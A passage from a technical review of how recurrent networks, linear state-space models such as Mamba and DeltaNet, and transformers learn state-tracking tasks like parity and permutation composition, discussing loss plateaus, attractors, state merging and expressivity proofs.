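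The effect was clearest in evidence accumulation, where the network receives pulses on two channels and must report which channel had more. Strong initial random weights make this task hard to learn. Of the 20 networks trained with the penalty, 14 got past the search phase within 30,000 epochs, while none of the 20 trained without it did.

This is causal evidence that the penalty helps, but it doesn't show why. Slowly changing units also tend to carry gradients further back in time, so training may improve because the learning signal is better, whether or not new attractors form. Weight decay also helped some of these networks, though it shrank their recurrent weights too. A stronger TCR penalty often slowed further learning once a network had restructured, and it helped little when the starting weights were already suitable.

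Haputhanthri and colleagues intervened more directly by building the memory in before training. They set half of the units to follow x(t+1) = x(t) + C s(t), where s is the input and C the input weights, and the search phase for delayed addition disappeared. This is a marginally stable linear recurrence with a factor of 1, although they call it a manifold attractor. The plateau seems to be caused at least partly by a lack of usable memory at the start, as in the linear model of Proca and colleagues. The experiment does not support the idea that the memory has to consist of separate attractors.

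Attractors can also form with no task loss to reduce. In a network of 400 tanh units, Haputhanthri and colleagues presented 25 cues in turn. After each one they adjusted the weights with a local rule that pushed the activity to stay as it was:

ΔW_ij = −λ (r_i(t) − r_i(t−Δt)) r_j(t−Δt),

where r_i is the activity of unit i. After as few as 12 rounds, each cue led the state to its own fixed point, where the network stayed when the input ended. Storing cues this way takes no gradient through time and no target output. It establishes that training can create many attractors, and says nothing about why a task loss drops.

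Dinc and colleagues changed the output function instead. They report that networks could leave the zone where learning had stopped once the output switched more gradually between 0 and 1. This change does not itself alter the recurrence, so the stall must be partly due to how the loss depends on the hidden state. Allowing the recurrent matrix a higher rank, meaning more independent directions, also helped. At a high learning rate, the few networks that still learned had a rank of at least 10, although a rank of 1 is enough to solve the task.

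### State merging in streaming parity

Parity over long strings is a better task in which to look for true attractors. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained a network of 100 rectified linear units on every string of up to ten bits, using plain stochastic gradient descent without regularization. The network still answered correctly on strings of 10,000 bits.

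To follow how this ability developed, they extracted a finite automaton from the network after each epoch, meaning a set of states with a rule for moving between them after each input symbol. They fed in every training string, recorded the hidden state it produced, and treated two hidden states as the same if the distance between them was at most 1 per cent of the overall standard deviation.

At the start, small weights kept the hidden states close together, so the automaton had few states. It then grew into a complete tree, and the network fitted the training data by giving each string its own state. States began to merge at about the time the training loss reached zero. Once enough had merged for the automaton to become finite, the loss on longer strings dropped simultaneously for every length tested.

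In all 103,460 pairs that merged, both members required the same answer after every possible continuation. Many equivalent pairs stayed separate, so the final automaton had far more than two states. A standard algorithm for removing redundant states reduced it to the two-state machine that computes parity. Overall shrinkage can't explain the mergers, because the average distance between hidden states never fell during training.

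The explanation that van Rossem and Saxe give starts from two nearby hidden states that need the same output. If one already gives the right answer, moving the other towards it improves that answer too, because the output changes continuously with the state. In their simplified model, such a pair merges if

d² < N k s²,

where d is the initial distance between the states, s measures how steeply the output changes between them, N is the number of continuations in the training data, and k is the learning speed of the hidden states relative to that of the output.

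Small starting weights shrink the distances between hidden states by a factor G at each step, so longer strings begin with hidden states closer together. The condition then becomes C < N G^(n−m), where m is the length of the shorter string, n is the length of the shortest continuation and C is an unknown constant. If G = 0.5 and n = 0, going from m = 3 to m = 8 multiplies the right-hand side by 32. Consistent with this, mergers appeared in the experiment only above a certain string length.

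The model also accounts for the detour through a tree. A longer string applies the recurrent weights more often, so its hidden state moves faster during training, and two equivalent states can drift apart before they merge. Consistent with this, pairs whose strings differed more in length more often separated before merging. The model treats each hidden state as moving independently, but in the network all hidden states depend on the same weights, so the model describes a tendency rather than the full course of training.

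van Rossem and Saxe also varied the amount of training data and the initial weight scale. All the networks fitted their training data, but only those with enough data and small enough initial weights became finite automata. At the boundary, accuracy on strings of 100 bits jumped from 50 to 100 per cent. This is an intervention on the conditions for merging, and it confirms the direction of the prediction. It does not isolate merging itself, because the initial scale affects much else in training. Networks with tanh units, and networks trained on random automata of up to seven states, gave similar results.

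They did not test for attractors or bifurcations, but two of their results make attractors likely. Hidden states count as merged if they differ by up to 1 per cent, and these differences could grow over thousands of steps unless the network shrinks them. The simultaneous improvement at all lengths also suggests error correction, because a marginally stable solution, such as a factor of nearly −1, should reach longer strings gradually as the factor gets closer to −1.

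A bifurcation must then have occurred at some point in training. The initial recurrent matrix has a norm of about 0.2, so during a long run of zeros every state converges to the same point. The trained network must give different answers for a 1 followed by zeros and for zeros alone. If it does so for any number of zeros, it has gained a second long-run behaviour under the same input. The published measurements don't show when this happened. If it happened as states merged, the new attractors would explain the drop in loss on long strings but not the earlier fall in the training loss, which the tree had already brought close to zero.

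### Merging in a transformer's attention patterns

van Rossem and Saxe repeated the count of states in a one-layer transformer that learned modular subtraction, where the answer is the remainder after division by a fixed number. The number of distinct attention patterns first rose and then fell, as the number of hidden states had in the recurrent network. The transformer's own hidden states did not merge. With modular addition, attention patterns again separated and then merged while the number of hidden states kept rising. There was a less clear sign of merging in the value vectors and none in the keys.

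The number of states counted depends heavily on the threshold for treating two patterns as the same. Van Rossem and Saxe set this threshold to 1.25 times the largest distance at the start of training. Much larger or smaller values gave either a single state or the maximum number at every epoch. They had no intervention that produced or prevented merging in the transformer.

Even a robust result would mean something different in a transformer. In a recurrent network, two merged hidden states remain merged after any further input, so mergers can turn an infinite tree of states into a finite-state machine. A transformer has no state update to carry a merger forward to later positions. Modular subtraction also has short, fixed-length inputs, so it doesn't test whether a memory survives a longer sequence.

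## Training experiments on parity and group tasks in linear recurrent networks

A linear recurrence can fail a task either because no setting of its weights solves it or because gradient descent does not find a setting that does. Expressivity theorems distinguish the two cases by establishing which tasks a given kind of transition matrix can handle at any input length.

### Why positive factors fail on parity

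Merrill and colleagues proved in 2024 that transformers and common SSMs can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, which are those that threshold circuits of constant depth can solve. The proof assumes that the models have fixed depth and that their numerical precision grows only as the logarithm of the sequence length. Complexity theorists widely believe that composing permutations of five objects is outside TC⁰. Parity is inside it, so this limit does not explain Mamba's failure on parity.

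In principle, a model with positive factors can solve parity by counting. One component with a factor of 1 adds up the ones, and the output layer checks whether the total is odd. But Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* that the total needs more bits as the string grows, and that the output layer has to learn a function that flips each time the total increases by one.

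A model that stores numbers in a fixed number of bits cannot count indefinitely. In *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024) proved that, under this limit, diagonal models with non-negative factors cannot solve parity at arbitrary length, however many layers they have. Grazzi and colleagues extended this to any transition matrix whose eigenvalues are all real and non-negative. Their proof uses a string of ones. The first layer applies the same matrix at every step, so its stored state eventually stops changing, either because it converges or because it outgrows the available precision. The next layer then receives a constant input, so its state eventually stops changing too. The correct answer alternates with each additional one, so the model gets half of all long strings of ones wrong.

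Multiplying the state by −1 for each 1 in the string removes this obstacle, because the state then changes sign whenever the parity changes. Grazzi and colleagues made such solutions possible in Mamba by replacing each of its factors s, which lie between 0 and 1, with 2s − 1. Contrary to what Lahoti and colleagues write, real eigenvalues can express the rotation that solves parity, because it is a half turn, which just multiplies the state by −1. They cannot express most other rotations.

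The theorem does not specify whether the negative factor must depend on the input. S4D, an older diagonal SSM, has complex factors that stay the same at every step, while Mamba has input-dependent factors that are never negative. Khavari, Shakerinava and colleagues (2025), in *Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs*, asked whether a stack combining both kinds of layer could solve parity. It can handle a string of ones because an S4D layer can alternate on its own.

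A model that combines S4D and Mamba layers fails to compute parity on some strings. At finite precision, there is some number of steps W after which every S4D factor has rotated through a whole number of full turns. Suppose the input repeats a block made of a 1 followed by W − 1 zeros. Over each block, every S4D factor acts like a positive number, as Mamba's factors do. Every layer therefore settles into a cycle of states that is the same in each block, but the parity flips from one block to the next. To compute parity, a diagonal model therefore needs at least one layer whose factors depend on the input and are not restricted to positive values.

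An input-dependent transition matrix with non-positive eigenvalues is still not sufficient. Suppose a layer multiplies its state by an input-dependent positive factor and rotates it by a fixed angle. Its transition matrix meets both conditions, but the layer still fails on the same repeated string because the fixed rotations cancel over W steps. The sign or angle itself has to depend on the input.

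### Counting to three and composing permutations

Negative eigenvalues alone do not let a model count ones modulo 3. On a constant input, a layer whose eigenvalues are all real can at most settle into alternating between two values. A second layer that receives this alternation can produce a cycle of four, and L layers can produce only cycles whose length divides 2^L, which rules out a cycle of three. Grazzi and colleagues prove that counting modulo any number other than a power of two requires complex eigenvalues, either in a transition matrix or in a product of several. Real diagonal or triangular matrices cannot provide them, because their products are also triangular with real entries on the diagonal.

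A rotation by 120 degrees has the required eigenvalues, and three such rotations return the state to its starting point. A complex diagonal model can learn this rotation directly. DeltaNet, a form of linear attention, can build it from reflections. Its transition matrix is I − βvvᵀ, where the unit vector v and the number β depend on the input. This matrix multiplies the part of the state along v by 1 − β and leaves the part perpendicular to v unchanged. In the original model, β lies between 0 and 1. At β = 2 the matrix is a reflection (a Householder matrix), and two reflections in lines 60 degrees apart make a rotation by 120 degrees. Two such matrices cannot make this rotation if β stays in the original range, because their product then has only non-negative real eigenvalues.

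Reflections can also swap objects. With β = 2 and v = (1, −1, 0)/√2, the state (a, b, c) becomes (b, a, c). A permutation that moves m objects takes at most m − 1 swaps, so a permutation of five objects may need four reflections. In *DeltaProduct*, Siems, Carstensen and colleagues (2025) make the transition matrix a product of several Householder-type matrices. Using more of these matrices allows more complicated permutations but requires more computation. The matrices generally do not commute, so the state records the order of the swaps, which a diagonal layer cannot do.

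Grazzi and colleagues prove that a linear recurrence with enough such products and layers can imitate any finite automaton, although their construction may need up to 2ⁿ layers for an automaton with n states. They also prove that if every β is below 2, each eigenvalue of a product either equals 1 or has magnitude below 1. Exact rotations and swaps therefore lie on the stability boundary, like the other lasting memories of linear recurrences, and a slightly imperfect reflection loses some of the stored signal each time it is applied.

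### A plateau and a drop with one trainable factor

A model with a single weight, a, shows what training near this boundary can look like. Its state starts at 1, each 1 in the string multiplies the state by a, and each 0 leaves it unchanged. After k ones, the state is aᵏ and the target is (−1)ᵏ. For strings with 20 ones, the squared error is (a²⁰ − 1)² and its gradient is 40a¹⁹(a²⁰ − 1).

| a | Loss | Gradient | State after 100 ones | State after 1,000 ones |
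|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.00 | 0.00008 | Below 10⁻³⁰ | Below 10⁻³⁰⁰ |
| −0.9 | 0.77 | 4.7 | 0.00003 | Below 10⁻⁴⁵ |
| −0.99 | 0.03 | 6.0 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| −0.999 | 0.0004 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

With very small steps, *a* takes about 364 units of training time to move from −0.5 to −0.9 and about 0.012 to move from −0.9 to −0.99. At a learning rate of 0.0025, the largest that is stable near the solution, the loss plateaus for roughly 146,000 steps and then mostly disappears in five. No attractor forms during the drop, because zero is the only attractor for every *a* between −1 and 0 when the input is repeated ones.

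The plateau occurs because the strings are long. On strings of three random bits, the gradient pushes a towards −1 for any a between −1 and 1, and its magnitude is at least 0.6 for a between −0.5 and 1. Training only on long strings can also leave the model stuck. If half the strings contain 20 ones and half contain 21, and a starts at 0.5, then a settles near 0.86 with a loss of 0.995. Grazzi and colleagues and Lahoti and colleagues both include strings as short as three symbols in training, which should make both problems less severe.

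The memory's usable length is about 1/(1 + a) ones, so it grows continuously as a approaches −1. How gradual the growth looks depends on how the model computes a. If training adjusts a directly with a learning rate of 0.001, the usable length can grow from 100 to about 4,000 in three steps. In DeltaNet with the wider range, a corresponds to 1 − 2σ(z), where σ is the sigmoid and z is a learned function of the input. If plain gradient descent adjusts z in very small steps, the usable length grows only as the square root of training time, as it does with Mamba's gate.

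A linear network learning parity should therefore handle strings of 100 bits before strings of 1,000, and those before strings of 10,000. A nonlinear network that gains two attractors should instead improve at all these lengths together, as van Rossem and Saxe's network did.

### Trained models on parity and modular arithmetic

Grazzi and colleagues trained two-layer networks on parity strings of 3 to 40 bits for 100,000 steps and tested them on strings of 40 to 256 bits. They also trained three-layer networks on modular arithmetic, which means evaluating expressions such as 2 − 3 − 3 × 2 modulo 5. The table gives the best score from three seeds, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

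| Model | Parity | Modular arithmetic, no brackets |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba, factors from 0 to 1 | 0.000 | 0.095 |
| Mamba, factors from −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.241 |
| DeltaNet, eigenvalues from 0 to 1 | 0.017 | 0.314 |
| DeltaNet, eigenvalues from −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.971 |
| sLSTM, a nonlinear recurrent network | 1.000 | 0.787 |

These results fit the theorems well. With negative factors, both linear models solve parity, but only DeltaNet, whose matrices are not diagonal, comes close to solving arithmetic modulo 5. The median scores over seeds were almost the same as the best scores on parity but lower on arithmetic, at 0.826 for the extended DeltaNet and 0.124 for sLSTM. sLSTM is nonlinear and can represent a solution, but most of its runs did not find a good one.

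Mamba-3 uses rotations instead. At each step it multiplies its state by a positive factor below 1 and rotates pairs of components by angles that depend on the input. Lahoti and colleagues raised the maximum training length from 40 to 160 in stages and tested at length 256. They used one layer for parity and three for arithmetic, and reported the best result from a sweep over two model widths and eight learning rates. *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (2026) repeats the comparison. Each cell in the table gives the scaled accuracy in per cent, first from Lahoti and colleagues and then from the later paper.

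| Model | Parity | Modular arithmetic, no brackets |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-3 | 100 / 100 | 98.5 / 95.7 |
| Mamba-3, fixed rotation | 1.6 / 4.1 | 20.7 / 25.5 |
| Mamba-3, no rotation | 2.3 / 3.0 | 1.5 / 49.0 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.9 / 3.9 | 47.8 / 36.8 |

The fixed-rotation model combines an input-dependent decay with a constant angle in the same layer, as in the case described above, and it fails on parity as predicted. On a modulo-3 task in the later paper, Mamba-3 scored 95.3 per cent, while the other three models scored below 1 per cent. The parity result holds in both papers, but the partial scores on arithmetic vary widely between them. The model without rotation scored 1.5 per cent in one and 49.0 per cent in the other, so small differences in these scores mean little.

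*Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* calls the successful regime "underdamped", meaning the state oscillates as it decays. An underdamped oscillator has one resting point, so this description doesn't support the idea that training has created several attractors. Mamba-3 also needs very weak decay. It can retain a tenth of a stored signal over 256 symbols only if its decay factor averages at least 0.991 per step.

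Errors in the angle accumulate too. If each 1 rotates the state by slightly more than half a turn, and the output depends on which side the state points to, the answer reverses once the total error passes 90 degrees. With 128 ones, the error per 1 must therefore stay below 0.7 degrees for the answer to be correct. On somewhat longer strings, such a model would score below chance, while a model whose signal had faded would score at chance. No published parity score for Mamba-3 covers strings longer than 256 symbols, so the scores cannot show which kind of error comes first.

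Khavari and colleagues trained models on strings of eight bits and tested them on strings of up to 10,000. Two-layer S4D, Mamba and hybrid models reached between 99.7 and 100 per cent accuracy in training but 50 per cent on longer strings. There are only 256 strings of eight bits, so a model can score highly in training without learning an algorithm for parity. An ordinary recurrent network with eight hidden units scored 100 per cent both in training and on longer strings. The experiment confirms the predicted failure but does not test the remedy, a linear model with input-dependent negative factors.

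### Trained models on permutations

For permutations of five objects, Grazzi and colleagues trained on 1.6 million sequences for 100 epochs, with three seeds. Training sequences had 32 or 64 tokens and test sequences had 500. They measured sequence accuracy, which counts a sequence as correct only if every output is correct.

When the inputs were only swaps, one layer of DeltaNet with the wider range learned the task fully, although the products still covered all 120 permutations. Five layers with the original range generalised only slightly beyond the training length. Adding permutations of three objects made every model worse, though five layers of DeltaNet with the wider range still generalised well. With arbitrary permutations, every model's accuracy fell to zero before length 30, within the training length.

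Grazzi and colleagues then gave the model four tokens for each permutation, three of them blank, so that DeltaNet could apply four reflections, one per token. Its best five-layer run stayed accurate up to about 200 tokens, or 50 permutations, but one of the three runs never reached good accuracy. A suitable product of reflections provably exists, but gradient descent found a good approximation in only some of these runs. Mamba did poorly in every version, with or without negative factors.

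Mamba with the wider range surprisingly did best on addition modulo 60, despite its diagonal matrices. Grazzi and colleagues suspect that it learned a shortcut, because it did not generalise very well to longer sequences. They ran this experiment with a single seed.

Mamba-3 has a different weakness on permutations. Its rotations all take place in the same fixed planes, so they commute, meaning that the order of two inputs does not affect their combined rotation. *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3* (2026) adds an input-dependent reflection and reports better tracking than standard Mamba-3, both on a set of permutations that generates all 120 permutations of five items and on a shell game with continuous observations.

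### From final scores to learning curves

Grazzi and colleagues, Khavari and colleagues, and Lahoti and colleagues report only final results on these tasks. The training curves that Grazzi and colleagues and Lahoti and colleagues show are for language modelling. Their experiments therefore show what trained linear networks can do, but not whether the ability appeared suddenly or whether performance at different sequence lengths improved together.

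Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, study how networks learn to output the product of k group elements. Their theory covers two-layer feedforward networks with a polynomial activation and very small initial weights. It describes learning in terms of irreducible representations, the smallest sets of matrices that multiply the way the group elements combine. For parity, the only nontrivial one assigns 1 to a zero and −1 to a one, as in the one-weight model. For addition modulo 3, a rotation by 120 degrees represents adding 1.

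Marchetti and colleagues prove that these networks learn one representation at a time (with its complex conjugate, if it has one). During a plateau, neurons with tiny weights align with the representation that best matches the remaining error, then grow quickly, and the loss drops. The order depends on how the inputs encode the group, and longer sequences favour lower-dimensional representations. With one-hot inputs, where each group element has its own unit, the measure that determines the order is 1.4 times as large for a one-dimensional real representation as for a two-dimensional real one at sequence length k = 2, and 23 times as large at k = 10.

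This stepwise drop in loss, like the one in Saxe and colleagues' feedforward networks, involves no hidden-state bifurcation. Learning long sequences this way is inefficient. For a cyclic group of 10 elements, the construction uses 30 hidden units at k = 2 and 28,160 at k = 10.

A recurrent network can avoid this growth by combining one element at a time. Marchetti and colleagues construct such a solution for a network that squares its hidden units, and the network's width does not depend on k. When they trained recurrent networks on pairs of modular sums, the networks also learned the representations one at a time, and the recurrent weights became roughly block diagonal, with one block per representation. They call this partial evidence and do not prove that training finds the solution in general.

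These recurrent networks are nonlinear in their state, so attractors could have formed, but the published evidence is about the weights. A linear recurrence with input-dependent matrices might learn in similar stages, because its exact solutions are built from the same representations. The theorem does not cover that case, and learning products of a fixed length k does not show that the network will retain a memory over longer sequences.

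### Accuracy at lengths beyond training

The published length tests provide only indirect evidence about the prediction, because they compare lengths at the end of training rather than throughout it. A linear network close to the boundary but not on it should still fail at some finite length, while a latch should not.

As expected, nonlinear recurrent networks stayed accurate on sequences longer than those they were trained on. Khavari and colleagues trained one on 8-bit sequences, and it lost no accuracy at 10,000 bits. *State Propagation Also Satisfies* (2026) reports that an ordinary recurrent network trained on sequences of 16 symbols scored 1.000 at lengths 16, 32, 48 and 64 in all five runs, on both parity and modulo-3 counting. In one Mamba run on each task, accuracy was at least 0.999 at length 16 but fell at length 64 to 0.70 on parity and 0.57 on modulo-3 counting. Mamba's decline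 is not a fair test, though, because its factors are positive and it therefore has no exact solution to approach.

The fair comparison is with linear networks that can represent the solution, and the evidence from these is mixed. Mamba and DeltaNet with negative factors solved parity almost perfectly on strings of up to 256 bits, about six times their maximum training length. Strings of 256 bits contain about 128 ones on average, so a factor of −0.99 instead of −1 would still leave 28 per cent of the signal. A perfect score at this length could therefore come from either a latch or an imperfect linear memory.

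The best support for the prediction comes from a simple baseline in Grazzi and colleagues' permutation experiments. The baseline learns an unrestricted 32 × 32 transition matrix for each input, and nothing keeps those matrices on the stability boundary. In some set-ups, its accuracy fell quickly beyond a certain sequence length. Grazzi and colleagues think the matrices were probably too far from norm 1, which made part of the state vanish or explode, but they did not measure this directly.

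Rounding could make the prediction fail even for a linear network. DeltaNet's factor 1 − 2σ(z) rounds to exactly −1 once z exceeds about 18 in 32-bit arithmetic, or about 7 in bfloat16. If the factor for a 0 is also exactly 1, the model can track parity at any length without correcting errors. Accuracy that stays flat up to 10,000 bits would therefore not prove that a network has attractors. Disturbing the hidden state halfway through a string would be more informative, because only a latch would correct the error.

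## Training experiments on state tracking in transformers

A transformer computes each answer from the whole sequence so far and has no hidden state that an experimenter could disturb halfway through a string. It can take only as many sequential steps as it has layers. Applying 100 updates one after another would take about 100 layers, but most transformers in these experiments have 16 or fewer. Many of them still learn to track states, often after a plateau, so they must use a method other than applying the updates one at a time.

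### Shortcuts of limited depth

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) defines a shortcut as a solution whose number of layers grows more slowly than the sequence length. The most general shortcut combines updates instead of computing each state in turn. Given four permutations a, b, c and d, one layer can compute the products ab and cd, and the next can multiply these to get abcd. Each further layer doubles the number of updates covered, so seven layers are enough for 100 updates. Liu and colleagues prove that transformers can simulate any finite automaton this way.

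For some tasks, a transformer needs only a fixed number of layers, whatever the input length. For parity, one attention layer can weight every bit equally, so its output is the share of ones in the string. The feedforward layer, which processes each position separately, then converts that share into "odd" or "even". Similar shortcuts exist for every automaton that breaks down into modular counters and simple memory cells. Permutations of five objects do not break down this way, and the complexity limits described earlier apply to them.

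Liu and colleagues tested whether transformers learn shortcuts by training models with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99 per cent accuracy on new sequences of the same length. But training was unstable, and some runs lost accuracy as it continued.

The parity models failed on strings with unusual numbers of ones and on strings longer than those in training. The shortcut explains these failures because, like a linear recurrence that counts ones, it must classify each count as odd or even, including counts absent from training. It must also recover the count from an average, which shifts by 0.01 when one bit changes at length 100 but by only 0.0001 at length 10,000. LSTMs had perfect accuracy in the same tests.

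### Two algorithms for composing permutations

*(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, by Li, Guo and Andreas, examines the internals of trained models to find out which shortcut they use. The models came from the Pythia and GPT-2 families and were trained on about a million sequences of 100 permutations of three or five objects.

Li, Guo and Andreas used two main methods. They trained linear probes to read the current state or its parity from each layer. They also ran each model on a sequence whose first permutation they had changed, restored the original activations for the opening positions at one layer, and checked whether the model gave its original answer again. If a model combines neighbouring products, information about the first permutation moves twice as far with each layer, so the number of opening positions they need to restore grows exponentially with depth.

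Some models showed this pattern, which Li, Guo and Andreas call the associative algorithm. Others used a parity-associative algorithm. These models computed in early layers whether the total permutation was odd or even, and found the rest by combining products. Some of their early attention heads focused on odd permutations. In one such model for three objects, the clearest of these heads favoured odd permutations at 90 per cent of the sequence lengths tested, compared with 3 per cent for the clearest head in an associative model. No model showed signs of updating the state step by step. Li, Guo and Andreas stress that these patterns are necessary for each algorithm but don't prove that a model uses it.

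Changing only the order of the training data could change which algorithm a model learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative and parity-associative algorithms. Pythia models tended towards the associative algorithm if they had already been trained on ordinary text, and towards the parity-associative one if they started from random weights. Model size had little effect. Training on parity first pushed models towards the parity-associative algorithm, even Pythia models already trained on ordinary text. Training first on artificial documents with recurring topics pushed models towards the associative algorithm, while training first on random documents had no effect.

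The two algorithms also produce different learning curves. A parity-associative model predicted parity accurately over all 100 positions before it did the same for the exact state. With five objects, parity narrows the 120 possible arrangements to 60, so a model that knows only parity can't get its loss below ln 60 ≈ 4.09, compared with ln 120 ≈ 4.79 for guessing. In an associative model, parity and state accuracy improved together, and the loss usually fell faster and further.

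In both Pythia runs that Li, Guo and Andreas followed in detail, accuracy rose on shorter sequences first and then on longer ones. In van Rossem and Saxe's recurrent network, by contrast, accuracy on long strings rose at every tested length at the same time.

### Transformers that stop at a partial solution

In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, Zhang and Li (2026) trained small transformers from scratch, and many never got past a partial solution. The clearest case is a four-layer model trained on permutations of four objects. After five million updates, it tracked the exact state reliably only up to position 9. From position 17 to 100, it got the parity right 99.67 per cent of the time. Each parity has 12 possible arrangements, and when the model got the parity right, it chose the correct arrangement 8.28 per cent of the time, almost exactly the one in twelve expected from guessing.

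Zhang and Li prove that, for uniformly random inputs, a model that ignores the order of the permutations cannot do better than this on long sequences. The four-layer model may also have been too shallow. If each layer combines neighbouring products in pairs, four layers cover only 16 updates, and Liu and colleagues found that the harder groups required deeper networks.

Zhang and Li propose that the plateau occurs because gradients cancel. Examples with the same parity but different exact states push the weights in different directions, so little remains after averaging. At position 40, the combined signal was 0.8 to 3.3 per cent of what it would have been if all the individual signals had pointed the same way. To test this, they altered the gradients during training without directly changing the model's outputs. General disturbances did not extend the range of exact tracking. A push in a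 direction taken from later training improved accuracy locally but did not extend the range either. Cancellation is a plausible obstacle, but nobody has shown that it causes the plateau.

LSTMs and gated recurrent units with similar numbers of parameters also went through partial solutions, but many then learned to track the state almost exactly. On A5, the group of 60 permutations, all six runs at suitable learning rates passed through a stage in which they narrowed the state down to three possibilities. At this stage, Zhang and Li replaced three to seven components of the hidden state with those from another sequence. Over the next 50 positions, 90.0 to 99.9 per cent of predictions followed the inserted memory, which shows that a small part of the recurrent state holds it. The swap does not test for an attractor, which would require making a small disturbance and checking whether it shrinks.

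### Slow learning in the attention layer

Two other studies intervened more successfully on plateaus, although their main tasks did not require tracking a state. *Eureka-Moments in Transformers* (Hoffmann, Schrodi and colleagues, 2023) used images containing two digits and two items of clothing. The model had to name one item if the digits matched and the other if they did not. The loss depended only on the final answer. The transformers soon learned to recognise clothing but chose between the items at random, often for hundreds of epochs, before suddenly learning to compare the digits.

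Hoffmann and colleagues trace the delay to softmax attention, which gave the digits small and nearly uniform weights. The formula for attention shows why this slows learning. If s is the score of one position, a its attention weight and v its value, then

∂L/∂s = a g·(v − y),

where y is the layer's output and g is the gradient of the loss L with respect to y. A position with little weight gives its own score little gradient, so the model is slow to start attending to it. In the first layer, the gradients for the key and query weights were between a third and a tenth of the size of those for the value weights.

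They tested this explanation by changing the temperature, a number that divides the attention scores before the softmax. A lower temperature makes attention more selective. A variant called NormSoftmax uses the spread of the scores as the temperature when that spread is small.

| Change | Runs that learned the comparison | Average epoch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 of 10 | 207 |
| Rescaled gradients for the attention weights | 10 of 10 | 119 |
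| Lower temperature | 10 of 10 | 67 |
| NormSoftmax | 10 of 10 | 28 |

In a harder version, where the digits and clothing could swap places, NormSoftmax worked in three of four runs and rescaling the gradients worked in none. Training the standard model for 3,000 epochs worked in every run. The standard model's gradient had therefore become small but not zero, as it does near a saddle.

Softmax cannot fully explain the plateaus, because Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, also found them in a one-layer transformer with linear attention, although softmax made them longer. The model read 16 numbers and had to write the sum of each neighbouring pair, modulo 17. During the plateau it wrote the first output correctly, because that output was a copy of the first input, and then tended to repeat the same number.

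Attention to the correct inputs was already increasing before the loss dropped. Gopalani and Hu shortened the plateau by multiplying the attention weights at those positions by 10 during training, and lengthened it by multiplying them by 0.2 or 0.5. When they supplied the attention layer and embeddings from a trained model and retrained the rest, the plateau largely disappeared. Supplying a trained feedforward layer did not have this effect. These interventions are good evidence that learning where to attend was the bottleneck, though they don't explain why it was slow. In the earlier *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024) found that attention heads took on interpretable patterns when the loss suddenly dropped in a model that filled in missing matrix entries.

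Gopalani and Hu's linear model, like other linear-attention models, has a transition matrix that never changes, so a new attractor in the recurrence cannot explain the drop.

### Clusters across layers

To act as an attractor in a memory task, something in the transformer must recover from small disturbances and hold information over sequences of any length. Representations that form clusters across layers can meet the first condition, because a nonlinear layer can pull nearby vectors together. For example, in the parity-associative models for three objects, the representations of the six states lay at the corners of a triangular prism near the final layer.

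They do not meet the second condition, because an ordinary transformer soon runs out of layers and no later position reads the final layer's output. The associative algorithm also does not correct larger errors, because a product of permutations is always wrong if exactly one of them is wrong.

A different kind of clustering appears before a model has learned its task. In Gopalani and Hu's model, the vectors at different output positions became almost parallel during the plateau, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95, where 1 means the same direction. In several Pythia models, the similarity rose from between 0.4 and 0.65 to above 0.9 within a few training steps. In OLMo-2 7B, another open language model, it was about 0.93 at step 150 and 0.43 at step 600. These measurements compare different positions, not disturbed copies of one state, so they don't show convergence to an attractor.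 The clustering also fades as performance improves, whereas in the classical account, attractors form as the network learns.

A looped transformer applies the same layers repeatedly, so for a fixed input its update can be repeated indefinitely, and "attractor" keeps its usual meaning along the loop. The available results do not suggest that training reliably creates attractors that preserve the computation. In experiments on knowledge graphs, *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) found that repeated updates degraded the intermediate states and that the loop did not reliably repair them. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) reports that repetition extended state tracking to longer sequences, but accuracy approached chance on much longer ones.

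### Saturated attention

Attention is saturated when nearly all its weight goes to one position. Small changes to the scores then hardly affect the output, and the scores receive little gradient. This resembles the latching–gradient trade-off, but the effect is limited to the choice of position. An error in the value stored there passes through almost unchanged, and so does the gradient to that value.

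Saturation also weakens as sequences get longer if the scores stay bounded. If one position's score is 10 higher than all the others, it receives 99.5 per cent of the weight among 100 positions, 69 per cent among 10,000 and 18 per cent among 100,000. To keep its share constant, its lead would have to grow with the logarithm of the length. Likewise, the merging attention patterns that van Rossem and Saxe found do not necessarily provide lasting memory. The term "attractor" is therefore misleading here, because attention does not repair the stored information or hold its pattern over unlimited length.

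### Written-out states

A transformer can also write down each intermediate state and read it when computing the next. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, trained GPT-2-like models to do this on A5 and two other groups of 60 elements. The models computed each new state mainly from the previous state and the current input, using feedforward layers near the end of the network. In the last of these layers, 90 per cent of the neurons could be matched to particular states.

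Gopalani and Hu's model learned to compute running sums modulo 17 in a similar way, by attending to the current input and its own previous output. The loss on this task also plateaued and then dropped suddenly, although the recurrence ran through the text the model wrote.

This loop comes closest to a latch. When the model picks the most probable token, a disturbance too small to change that choice does not reach the written state. This removes the disturbance completely if later steps read only the token, but attention can also read the disturbed activations that produced it. A disturbance large enough to change the token is like one that pushes a recurrent network into another basin. Applying correct updates to a wrong state never leads back to the right one, because every update in a group is reversible.

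Zhang, Du and colleagues tested larger errors by replacing written states with wrong ones. Errors in older states did little harm, but an error in the latest state reduced accuracy on the next state to 0.017, about the level of guessing. Training with such errors raised accuracy to 0.896. The researchers suggest that the model learned to recover the correct state from activations at the previous step. If so, it corrected errors by using a second copy of the information rather than by returning to an attractor.

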